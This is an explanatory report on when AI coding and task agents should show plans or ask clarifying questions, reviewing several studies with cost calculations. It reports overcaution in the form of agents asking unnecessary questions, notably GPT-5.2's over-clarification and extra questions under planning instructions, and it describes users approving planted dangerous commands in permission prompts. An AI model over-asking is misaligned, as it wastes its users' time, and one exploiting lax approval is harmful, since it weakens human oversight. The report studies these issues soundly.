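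When the researchers restated the current request in full at every turn, GPT 5.5's score on database queries with two switches rose from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single message. Instructing the model to list the relevant conditions before answering also helped, but less. In the experiment, the script supplied the full reminder, which was always right. A working agent would have to write its own. If it showed that reminder to the manager, the manager could correct an outdated item before the agent acted on it.

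## Plans and drafts shown for approval

A reminder such as "fiscal quarter, one page, bad news first" is in effect a very short plan. Users can catch mistakes in a plan or draft that questions would miss, because the agent doesn't have to know which of its guesses is doubtful.

### What each one lets the user correct

| What the agent shows | Example | What the manager can correct | What the manager can't see |
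|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Add up sales for May to July, write one page, send it to you" | The agent's reading of the request, and its steps | How the result will read |
| Partial draft | The opening paragraph | Tone, emphasis and any fact on the page | The unwritten parts, and where the figures came from |
| Set of options | A blunt opening and a reassuring one | The choice between them | Options the agent left out |
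| Permission prompt | "Allow access to the sales database?" | Whether this one action happens | What the agent will do with the data |

A plan usually takes less work to correct than a draft because the agent has done less by that point. A permission prompt usually accepts only yes or no, so the person answering it can stop the action but not redirect it.

Plans for coding work often describe how the agent will proceed. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined 85 plan files from 10 open-source projects, though 66 of the files came from one project. Implementation steps appeared in 54 files, file names and locations in 46, testing in 40 and architecture in 26. These counts exclude sections that mainly state the goal or scope, where a misunderstanding is probably easiest to spot. A user who reads only the steps has to infer from them how the agent interpreted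 the request.

### From request to approved plan in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, has a mode in which it plans before it changes anything (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). A developer could, for example, use this mode to plan moving a customer database to a new system.

1. **Start.** The developer types a command, presses a keyboard shortcut or simply asks for a plan. From then on, the agent can't modify any files except its own plans.
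2. **Explore.** The agent searches the code and reads the documentation. Through read-only connections to other services, it can also look at a reported problem on GitHub or the structure of the database itself.
3. **Ask.** The agent can pause its research to offer options, ask about a design choice or find out where a hidden configuration file is. Here, it might ask whether the old database has to stay online during the move.
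4. **Propose.** The agent presents a strategy for the developer to review.
5. **Revise.** The developer asks for changes in conversation until the plan looks right.
6. **Execute.** The developer switches to a mode that allows editing, and the agent starts work.

The agent reads first, then asks questions, and only then writes code, so if the developer finds a misunderstanding in step 5, the agent has lost reading and planning time but hasn't damaged the database.

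The read-only restriction protects the files but does not help make the plan correct. Kipruto and colleagues write that the questions ensure a plan that "aligns perfectly with your vision", but they report no test of this.

### When a plan is worth a minute of reading

In the earlier example, the agent was 80% sure which quarter the manager meant, and a wrong summary would waste 30 minutes. Guessing would therefore waste 6 minutes on average, while asking would take 2.

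Now suppose the agent shows a one-line plan that takes 1 minute to read. Let *d* be the probability that the manager catches a wrong assumption in it. If correcting the plan takes no time, the expected cost in minutes is

1 + 6(1 − *d*).

This is less than the 2 minutes for a question when *d* is above 5/6 (about 83%), and less than the 6 minutes for acting unseen when *d* is above 1/6 (about 17%).

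| Chance that the manager catches a wrong assumption | Expected cost of the plan | Better than guessing (6 minutes)? | Better than asking (2 minutes)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 minutes | No | No |
| 50% | 4.0 minutes | Yes | No |
| 90% | 1.6 minutes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that knows what it is unsure about should usually ask, unless the manager reads plans carefully. But showing a plan is better than guessing silently, even if the manager reads it fairly carelessly. Plans are therefore most useful for guesses that the agent wouldn't have thought to ask about.

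A plan can also cover several guesses. If it contains three such guesses and takes 2 minutes to read, and the losses from wrong guesses add up, the total time lost is 2 + 18(1 − *d*) minutes. Three separate questions would take 6 minutes, so the plan is better if *d* is above 7/9 (about 78%). But this advantage disappears quickly as the plan gets longer. In the original example, with one doubtful guess, a plan that takes ten minutes to read is worse than guessing even if the manager catches every mistake.

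Corrections usually take time, too. If the manager needs 2 minutes to explain each one, showing a plan is better than asking a question only when *d* is above about 89%. The threshold for a plan to be better than a guess hardly changes, at 18%.

### Editable plans in use

Some research systems let the user edit the plan directly. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. If a request seems unclear, the agent asks about it first. It then writes a plan in numbered steps, which the user can rewrite, comment on or send back for a new version. The agent doesn't start until the user accepts the plan, and it needs approval again if it later replans.

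Such a plan can help even when the request is clear, because the user can correct a step that the agent had no doubts about and so would not have asked about. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of buying a charger for a Surface laptop. Looking on Amazon is a reasonable first step, but a user who knows that the official charger is sold only on Microsoft's site can change it.

In the main test of interaction, the agent worked with a simulated user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that have one checkable answer and often require browsing or reading files. The agent got 30.3% right when working alone, 42.6% when a stronger model played the user, and 51.9% when the user had extra information about each question.

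These results don't show how much the editable plan helped, because the simulated user did more than give feedback on it. It also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer when the agent produced none. The user with extra information helped a stuck agent in 10% of tasks and supplied the answer in 18%. Its extra information included a human-written solution, which often contained the answer, though the researchers told it not to give the answer away. The total gain was 21.6 points, so the answers it supplied could account for most of the gain if they were usually right. The simulated users also had no unstated wishes that a plan could have revealed.

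The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a pizza and working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save money. At least seven edited a plan before accepting it, usually to add personal preferences. Five found the plans wordy or said that single steps contained several ideas. Accepting a plan didn't settle every detail. While the agent was looking up aquarium prices, one participant found that it had assumed the user lived outside Washington state.

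The same people were less happy with permission prompts. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, and three found it excessive to approve a change of plan they had just requested. Four wanted a third choice besides approving or refusing.

In Magentic-UI, the agent does most of the work once the user has accepted the plan. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents a document editor in which a researcher and an agent divide the steps between them. The agent proposes several plans for a task such as a literature search. The researcher chooses one, edits it and decides who does each step. For example, the agent might search for papers and the researcher might pick out the important ones. The researcher can run one step at a time, correct its output and change the steps that follow.

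Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa on questions from their own projects. Their plans had 86 completed steps in total.

| What users did to the plan | Number | As a share of 86 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a step | 28 | 32.6% |
| Reassigned a step | 15 | 17.4% |
| Added a step | 12 | 14.0% |
| Deleted a step | 4 | 4.7% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that users accepted most steps as proposed. The steps may have been good, but busy users also accept mediocre steps, so the acceptance counts can't show how good the steps were.

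Participants found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat interface to the same agent, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 instead of 3. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness didn't differ significantly. With Cocoa, participants also spent less of the session just inspecting output (34% instead of 54%) and more of it changing that output. The chat interface had neither an editable plan nor editable results, so the comparison can't show which of these features helped. Feng and colleagues suggest comparing Cocoa with a chat agent that has to show an editable plan.

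Participants often changed later steps partway through a task, after seeing what earlier steps had produced. One participant read the agent's summaries of papers and then added a step asking for ideas on what to do next. If the system had required a final plan at the start, the plan would have left out this step, because the participant had no reason to ask for it yet.

The 90-minute lab session also gave a misleading picture of how people wanted to divide the work. Most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week, they kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions, close reading and developing arguments.

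### Better editing tools and worse plans

If users improve plans by editing them, better editing tools might lead to better plans. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AMBIPOM, a prototype that draws a plan as a diagram. Each box is a subtask for one of several specialised agents, and arrows show which results pass between boxes.

Thirteen people from an industrial research lab used two versions of the system, answering four questions with each, such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. Participants received a plan that might contain errors and had to repair it and find the answer. In the basic version, they could comment on the whole plan or edit single boxes and arrows by hand. The advanced version also let them comment on a selected part of the plan and merge or split boxes with the model's help.

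| Measure | Basic version | Advanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37 of 52 (71.2%) | 33 of 52 (63.5%) |
| Completeness of the plan (0 to 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Average time per task | 8.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Mental effort of editing the diagram (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The advanced tools made editing feel easier but didn't improve the answers. A difference of four answers is too small to show that the tools did harm, especially as all the participants came from one lab and knew language models well. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a planning tool by how pleasant it is to use.

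A separate test shows that a correct comment can still lead to a bad plan. The researchers damaged working plans and had a model repair each one from an accurate written instruction. On maths problems, the repaired plans gave the right answer 84.0% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan. When it rewrote only the selected part, the figure was 65.7% if it could see the rest of the plan and 54.5% if it couldn't. The partial rewrites left the rest of the plan untouched, as users would want, but the new part often didn't fit with it.

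This matters less for simple corrections. When the repair only changed the description of one step, such as replacing "calendar quarter" with "fiscal quarter", a partial rewrite succeeded 90% of the time and a complete rewrite 86%. Adding a step was much harder, and a partial rewrite without the rest of the plan succeeded only 13% of the time.

Users' corrections can also be wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the agent's plan, and some could also check or change each action. Involving users helped fix flawed plans and errors in carrying them out, but it took a lot of mental effort and made the plan worse in some tasks. The agent used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its planning mistakes are out of date, but users can probably still spoil a good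 plan.

That risk can easily outweigh the time spent reading. In the sales example, the agent's guess is right 80% of the time. If the manager turns a right plan into a wrong one with probability *f*, this adds 0.8 × 30 × *f* = 24*f* minutes to the expected time. Even at *f* = 5%, that is 1.2 minutes, which is longer than it took to read the plan. The manager is unlikely to get the quarter wrong, but could well replace the right database table with a wrong one.

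### Do users catch the mistakes?

The value of a plan depends heavily on *d*, and there is little direct evidence of how high *d* is. Two figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) seem relevant. Users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic published the figures in August to argue for fewer prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people approve prompts out of habit.

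The figures suggest that people treat plans and prompts differently, but rejection rates don't measure what share of errors people catch. Suppose 20 out of 100 plans contain a wrong assumption, and users reject 39 of the 100. They may have rejected all 20 faulty plans and 19 sound ones, perhaps because reading the sound ones suggested a better idea. Or they may have rejected 39 sound plans and accepted every faulty one. So *d* could be anything from 0 to 1. Similarly, users who reject 3% of prompts could be catching every dangerous command, if dangerous commands are rare enough.

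To measure how often people catch bad items, researchers have to know which items are bad. In a test of approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with their own files.

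If the manager caught wrong assumptions in plans at the same 13.6% rate, using the one-line plan would take 1 + 6 × 0.864 ≈ 6.2 minutes, slightly more than guessing. The manager should do better, since it's easier to recognise the wrong quarter in a report they asked for than to judge an unfamiliar command. Anthropic reports no such test of plans, so we don't know how much better.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome, then compared their answers with an expert rating of the plan. Participants who could edit the plans were no better than those who couldn't at judging which plans to trust. The researchers think plausible plans misled participants.

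People do look at plans when that is their job. In the AMBIPOM study, ten of the 13 participants inspected the plan carefully before running it. But they checked less as the session went on, and some eventually accepted results that merely looked plausible.

Users can also notice a problem and not correct it. One person using Magentic-UI saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." In the calculation, this counts as a mistake the user missed.

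### Assumptions in a fluent plan

Some mistakes are hard to catch because nothing in the plan looks like a guess. Leth (2026), a software developer who uses Claude Code, complains in *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* that considered decisions, defaults and assumptions all appear in the same confident tone. He finds that when a plan looks finished, he tidies up its details but leaves its overall shape alone.

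In one of Leth's projects, the agent proposed storing a user's list of categories in the app's settings, which was the obvious place. Leth asked what would happen with two devices. The settings didn't sync between devices, so he moved the categories into the app's main data. A reviewer who checked the plan step by step would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was an unstated assumption that each user had one device.

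The obvious remedy is for the agent to mark its assumptions. Instead of "add up sales for May to July and write one page", the manager would read:

- **From your request:** summarise sales for the board.
- **From the last board paper:** one page.
- **My assumption:** "last quarter" means the fiscal quarter, May to July.

The case for this format is that the manager has little time and doesn't need to check everything. The first line repeats the request, and the second has a source. Only the third depends on something the manager knows and the agent doesn't, so marking it should shorten the reading and raise *d*.

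However, an agent can mark only the assumptions it knows it is making. The agent that put the categories in the settings may never have considered a second device. Marks could make such mistakes harder to catch if users learn to skip unmarked lines.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 214 people were given writing tasks where an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered short questions about what the plan assumed. Others answered questions about how the result would change if one step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance (accepting AI output that one should have questioned) the most, without increasing mental load. Combining both kinds of questions seemed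 to bring no benefit.

So getting people to think about a plan's assumptions helps. But participants in this experiment had to look for the assumptions themselves, and that effort may have made them more careful. Labeling the assumptions for them might work less well. Participants also thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so asking users which format they prefer won't show which works better.

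The agent can instead show a concrete draft, which works best when mistakes are visible in the result. Leth observes that a mediocre screen layout is easy to recognise, but a mediocre data model looks like a good one until something has to change. Similarly, the manager can quickly judge the tone of an opening paragraph but can't tell from it whether the agent left out returned orders. Leth also advises asking for several options and their trade-offs, which may make the agent's choices easier to see. The first option shown can still anchor the user's judgement.

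None of these studies directly tested either remedy. A good experiment would give people a task with a known goal and a proposal containing one wrong assumption. Some would see an ordinary plan, some a plan with the assumption marked, and some a partial draft. The share of people in each group who corrected the mistake would estimate *d*. The experiment should also include a case where the agent failed to mark the wrong assumption, to test whether marks on other lines make people overlook it.

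### Do better models make plans unnecessary?

Nadeem (2026), in *Plan mode is dead*, argues that users need to review plans less and less. She built a desktop coding app, Nuanced, around detailed plans that the user and the agent worked out together before any coding began. It failed, and she gives several reasons:

- Models became good enough at exploring code and making reasonable assumptions that users had fewer decisions to make.
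- Users didn't want to read long specifications written by an AI. Her team added a guided tour of the important parts, which only put more text on the screen.
- The app made people finish thinking before they could build, although building was often what showed them what they wanted.

This is one developer's explanation of one product, but the calculation supports her first point for routine work. As the agent's guesses improve, reviewing its plans catches fewer mistakes. If a wrong guess wastes 30 minutes, spending a minute on a plan stops being worthwhile once the agent is right more than 29 times in 30 (96.7%), even if the reader catches every mistake. If a wrong guess wastes ten hours, the threshold rises to 99.8%. Even a better model can't work out which quarter the manager means if no record shows it.

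Her second point is an argument for short plans, since a one-line plan takes far less reading than the specifications her users ignored. Her third point fits what happened in Cocoa, where people kept changing their plans as results came in. It is a reason to show a few steps at a time, or build a small part early, instead of asking for approval of everything at once.

Nadeem writes that helping people understand what they are building matters more than ever, but that plan modes are the wrong way to do it. Anthropic's 39% figure, published a month before her essay, suggests that plans have not become a formality. It shows that users often wanted something other than what the agent was about to do, though not how many mistakes they caught.

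## What questions cost the user

In the examples so far, the sales manager takes two minutes to read a question and type a reply. But a question can also interrupt other work, require a decision the manager hasn't made, and make the manager less inclined to check the result.

| Cost | Example | What makes it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | Reading "Fiscal or calendar quarter?" and typing "fiscal" | Long questions, or facts the manager has to look up |
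| Interruption of other work | Leaving a negotiation, then picking up the thread again | Questions that arrive one at a time |
| Effort to form an answer | Deciding what tone suits the board | Preferences the manager hasn't formed yet |
| Less careful checking afterwards | Skimming the summary because the agent seems to have understood | A result that visibly follows the manager's replies |

Pu and colleagues list slightly different costs: interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust when it asks too much. The delay holds up the task more than the manager, and the agent can avoid some of it if it has other work to do. Their list leaves out checking, the easiest of the four costs to overlook because users don't feel it as a burden.

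Reducing one of these burdens can increase another. Five questions in one message interrupt the manager once but take longer to answer than a single question. Offering a choice of two tones takes less effort to answer than an open question, but the manager may want a third tone.

### When a question is unnecessary

Whether a question counts as over-asking depends on its effect on the result, not on how politely or clearly it is worded.

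Judging that effect after the answer has arrived is misleading. In the earlier example, an agent that was 80% sure of the fiscal quarter was right to ask, even though four out of five such questions will only confirm its guess. Counting every confirmation as over-asking would class most of the agent's good questions as mistakes.

A better test is to run the task several times without the answer and see how often the result suffers.

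### Removing details and watching what happens

Pu and colleagues built *LHAW* around this test. They took long tasks from three benchmarks and prepared them in four steps.

1. **Choose tasks that agents can do.** From MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers kept tasks that all three of their reference models had solved at least once in three attempts. Complete success was too rare in TheAgentCompany, so they kept 13 tasks on which agents passed at least half of the intermediate checkpoints on average.
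2. **Find the details.** Gemini 3 Flash picked out short pieces of information in each request. It rated how much damage a wrong value would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could work out the right one (guessability), using 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The priority of a detail is criticality × (1 − guessability). The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because nobody could guess it. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.
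3. **Remove one or two of them.** The procedure can delete a detail or replace it with vague or generic words. For the published tasks, the researchers used deletion.
4. **Run the shortened task.** Agents attempted it several times without being able to ask, and the results determined its label.

The deletions sometimes leave traces. One request was to make some column headings in a spreadsheet sky blue and centre the values. After the deletion, the request was for a new background colour, with no colour named, and included the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". Such an odd sentence suggests that something is missing, whereas real users often leave out details without any such sign.

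The final set has 285 shortened tasks.

| Label | What happened in the trial runs | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed | 50 | 40 | 31 | 121 |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeded, but the runs ended differently | 30 | 30 | 34 | 94 |
| Benign | The runs succeeded and ended the same way | 20 | 15 | 35 | 70 |

The totals don't show how often a missing detail matters, because the researchers chose the mix of tasks. Before that selection, 146 of the 233 shortened tasks from TheAgentCompany were outcome-critical and only 15 were benign. Even those counts came from a procedure designed to find important details.

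The labels are also less reliable than they look. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail three runs in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), which would make the missing detail look essential. Whether a detail is essential, and therefore whether a question about it is necessary, can also depend on the agent. On the 31 outcome-critical tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% in at least one of three attempts.

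### How much the answers recover

The researchers then let five models question a simulated user. The table shows the share of MCP-Atlas tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged over the five models.

| Label | Full request | Shortened, no questions | Shortened, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent | 97% | 65% | 73% |
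| Benign | 97% | 94% | 94% |

Questions helped a great deal when the missing detail was essential and not at all when it was benign. This is partly due to how tasks were labeled, since a task counts as benign only if agents already succeed at it. Still, any question about a benign task interrupted the user without making the agent more likely to succeed.

Even when the missing detail was essential, the models performed well below their results with the full request. Across all labels, asking questions raised the success rate on MCP-Atlas from 44% to 73%, compared with 96% for full requests. The gains were much smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (73% to 79%) and TheAgentCompany (30% to 37%).

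The models differed more in how many questions they asked than in how much they gained. Each made 300 attempts at the MCP-Atlas tasks.

| Model | Attempts with a question | Questions per such attempt | Solved without → with questions | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 1.73 | 42% → 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 1.10 | 47% → 78% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 1.11 | 39% → 71% | 0.17 |
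| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 1.06 | 46% → 72% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 1.05 | 44% → 65% | 0.15 |

(The paper's figures don't all agree. It also puts GPT-5.2's share of attempts with a question at 97%, which would be 291 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro's gain at 31 points instead of 26. The counts in the table match its figures for gain per question.)

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about two and a half times as many questions, which looks like over-asking. Some of it may be due to the instructions, which warned the agents that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. An agent that acts on this warning will ask more than it would in ordinary use.

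The gain per question is a poor guide to how much an agent should ask, because an agent can raise it by asking only its best question and skipping other worthwhile ones. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question of any model on any of the benchmarks, but it asked in only 18% of attempts, and its success rate rose by less than five points. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its 88% with the full requests. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing. A user who wanted working code would probably have accepted GPT-5.2's questions.

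### Users described as busy or available

An agent should ask a busy person fewer questions. To test whether Sonnet 4.5 does this, Pu and colleagues added a note about the user to its instructions. One note described a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, another a user who was working on other things but available, and a third an executive who was very busy and should not be disturbed. Progress in the table is the average share of checkpoints passed, which was 39.3% when the agent couldn't ask questions.

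| Description of the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% |
| None | 186 | 62.6% |
| Available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 64.9% |

The agent asked the waiting supervisor 80 more questions than it asked the user without a description. The extra questions added only 2.3 points of progress, or about 0.03 points each, so they are the first ones to cut.

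With the executive, though, the agent seems to have dropped useful questions as well as unimportant ones. It asked 62 fewer questions than it asked the user without a description and lost 6.6 points, or about 0.11 for each question it didn't ask. That is close to the average value of the 186 questions (0.125). It still asked the executive an average of 0.22 questions per attempt on benign tasks, where it could have done without them, compared with 0.99 for the supervisor on outcome-critical tasks.

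This experiment doesn't test whether an agent can judge how busy somebody is, because the notes also contained orders. The supervisor's note included an order not to guess, and the executive's included orders to interrupt only if the result would otherwise be factually wrong and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. Sonnet 4.5 can evidently follow such orders to some extent. An agent that sees only a full calendar would have to work out for itself when to interrupt.

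### Too many questions and too few

Pu and colleagues also had a language model look for seven kinds of failure, including over-clarification and under-clarification, in the attempts where an agent had asked a question. They did this for MCP-Atlas, according to their own summary of the study.

| Model | Over-clarification | Under-clarification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 25% |
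| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 31% |

An agent can ask too much and too little in the same attempt, for example by asking three times about the file format and never about the missing date range.

The table probably makes the Gemini models look better than they are, because it leaves out attempts in which the model asked no questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked none in 168 of its 300 attempts, and its worst cases of under-asking may well be among those.

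The figures for over-clarification are also hard to interpret. The judge looked for repeated questions, questions that the request had already answered, and several questions that brought little improvement. Only the last criterion depends on the result. GPT-5.2's figure of 38% is a share of attempts, so it doesn't show what share of its questions were unnecessary.

The judge most often criticized the quality of the questions. It faulted 97% of GPT-5.2's attempts for this, mainly because the model combined several questions into one. That seems harsh, because "Which quarter, and how long?" interrupts the manager once instead of twice, though a person may find a compound question harder to answer completely. The simulated user has no other work, so it doesn't benefit from fewer interruptions.

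Under-clarification was more common in failed attempts, averaging 48% compared with 26% in all attempts with a question. Poor questions may have caused some of the failures, but the hardest tasks may also have been difficult both to ask about and to complete.

Making an agent plan can lead it to ask more questions where they aren't needed. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 73% of attempts with the simplest set-up and in 80% when instructed to plan explicitly. On benign tasks, the share rose from 58% to 88%, though this comparison is rough because there were only 15 such tasks. Planning seems to have helped the model identify more uncertainties but not decide which of them mattered. The planning version also solved slightly fewer tasks overall (37% compared with 40%).

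### A score that charges for every question

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine rewards for good work and restraint in household robots. In its simulation, a robot helps a person during 12 one-hour periods a day, over several days. The robot sees the person begin an activity and has to work out what help they need next. Before acting, it can ask what the person is trying to achieve or which task they want done, and it remembers the answers on later days.

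If *A* is the share of steps in which the robot gave the right help, and *r* is the average number of questions per step, the score is

*U* = *A* / (1 + *r*).

A robot that never asks scores *U* = *A*. A robot that asks scores higher only if its accuracy is more than 1 + *r* times as high. The table shows the accuracy at which the two would score the same.

| Accuracy without asking | One question every four steps | One every two steps | One every step |
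|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 60% | 75% | 90% | Impossible |
| 80% | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |

So a robot can become more accurate by asking more and still get a lower score. If questions at every second step raise its accuracy from 60% to 80%, its score falls from 0.60 to 0.80/1.5 ≈ 0.53. Asking more raises the score only if the extra questions improve accuracy enough to offset the penalty for asking. In a study by He and colleagues, robots that could ask did better on both accuracy and this score than those that only inferred, which means that their questions usually improved accuracy enough.

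The formula also penalizes each question, and strangely, the penalty is larger for robots with higher scores. Over *T* steps with *K* questions, the score *U* is the number of correct steps divided by *T* + *K*. One more question adds 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score only if it adds more than *U* correct steps. A robot with a score of 0.3 therefore benefits from a question that is expected to add more than 0.3 correct steps, while a robot with a score of 0.8 needs one that adds more than 0.8. The threshold is nearly three times as high for the better robot, even though a question interrupts the person in the house just as much in both cases.

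It does make sense to count correct steps on later days toward making up for a question. A question such as "Do you always have tea after dinner?" can become worthwhile over time if the robot remembers the reply. The same should be true of an agent that asks the sales manager once whether "quarter" always means the fiscal quarter.

### Questions in real coding sessions

Simulated users don't get annoyed by questions or become unavailable, so evidence from real work is useful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some, based partly on 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions also increased faster with task complexity than users' interruptions did.

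The agent's tendency to ask more often on complex tasks is what one would expect if it is aware of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions, however, that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks. Complex tasks also tend to contain more decisions, so even an agent that asked at random would have more chances to ask.

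Claude sorted a sample of the stops and interruptions by reason. These were the most common.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
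| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were about vague or incomplete requests. Some of the choices between approaches must also have concerned what the user wanted, but others were probably about technical methods, and the categories don't separate the two. Most of the remaining stops were for things other than clarifying the request, such as getting a password.

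The stops also differ in how much time and thought they require from the user, which an average time per question would hide. Supplying a password takes a moment if the user has it at hand. Producing a test result may take ten minutes, and choosing between two database designs may need serious thought even though the reply is one word.

How much a question interrupts the user also depends on how long the agent has been working. The median turn, from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and after a wait that short the user is often still looking at the screen. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. A user who gets a question after that long has probably started something else.

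The users' interruptions provide some evidence about whether the agent asks too few questions. Nearly a third supplied context or corrections, and the agent could perhaps have asked for some of that information. In other cases, the user may not have known that the information mattered until the agent went wrong.

Five percent of interruptions were to change the requirements. This is one of the few figures from real use about needs that appear or change during the work, but it probably understates how often this happens, because it excludes users who let the agent finish and then ask for something different. And because it is a share of interruptions, it doesn't show in how many tasks the requirements changed.

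Measuring how much questions burden users requires more than counting them. Researchers would need to record how long people took to reply, how often they ignored a question or abandoned the task, and how long they needed to get back to other work.

### Less checking after a good question

The remaining cost appears only after the user has answered. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured it in an experiment with 180 people, who each worked through three everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment or planning a trip to New York. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the others without asking any.

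Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the scenario left open. In one scenario, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they would rather install it themselves or have somebody do it. Each participant received three answers, of which one met all the requirements and two broke one each. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that the participant could install themselves, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the answer with them.

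In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the questions had no effect.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | 0.003 |
| Time spent deciding what to change | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds | 0.024 |
| Accepted unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% | 0.024 |
| Accepted unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
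| Accepted unchanged, faulty answers | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Named the mistake in a faulty answer | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.043 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.009 |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied, spent less time on the answer and accepted more faulty ones. The effects are small to moderate. Review time fell by 0.54 standard deviations and acceptance rose by 0.38. (The times are simple averages. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and scenarios put the fall in review time at 23%.)

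Participants distinguished correct answers from faulty ones about equally well with and without questions. They accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without questions and 24 points more often with them. But questions made them more willing to accept both kinds, and because two thirds of the answers were faulty, they accepted many more mistakes. This willingness would do less harm with an assistant that is nearly always right, and would save its users time.

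Some of the extra acceptance was also reasonable. When the assistant hadn't asked questions, its answer followed a randomly chosen preference, so participants had more to object to besides the planted mistake. In that group, participants made requests based on personal preference for 18% of the faulty answers, compared with about 11% in the group that was asked questions. The drop in the share who named the mistake, a more direct measure of careless checking, could be due to chance.

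More worryingly, participants in the group with questions accepted faulty answers more often when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was in a part it hadn't (43%, *p* = 0.019). The 43% is close to the 39% in the group without questions. Participants also named the mistake less often when it was in a part they had discussed (23%) than when it was in a part they hadn't (37%).

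Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. A person who has just discussed the installation with the assistant may feel that the matter is settled. Or the paragraph may look right because it follows their choice, while the paragraph on the third part follows a random one. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because every question also led to a more personal answer. A further experiment could collect everyone's preferences a week earlier and give everyone answers that fit them, but have the assistant ask only half of the participants about those preferences again. If the participants who were asked again still checked less, the conversation itself would be responsible.

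Participants left unchanged 24% of the faulty paragraphs in which they later said they had noticed the problem.

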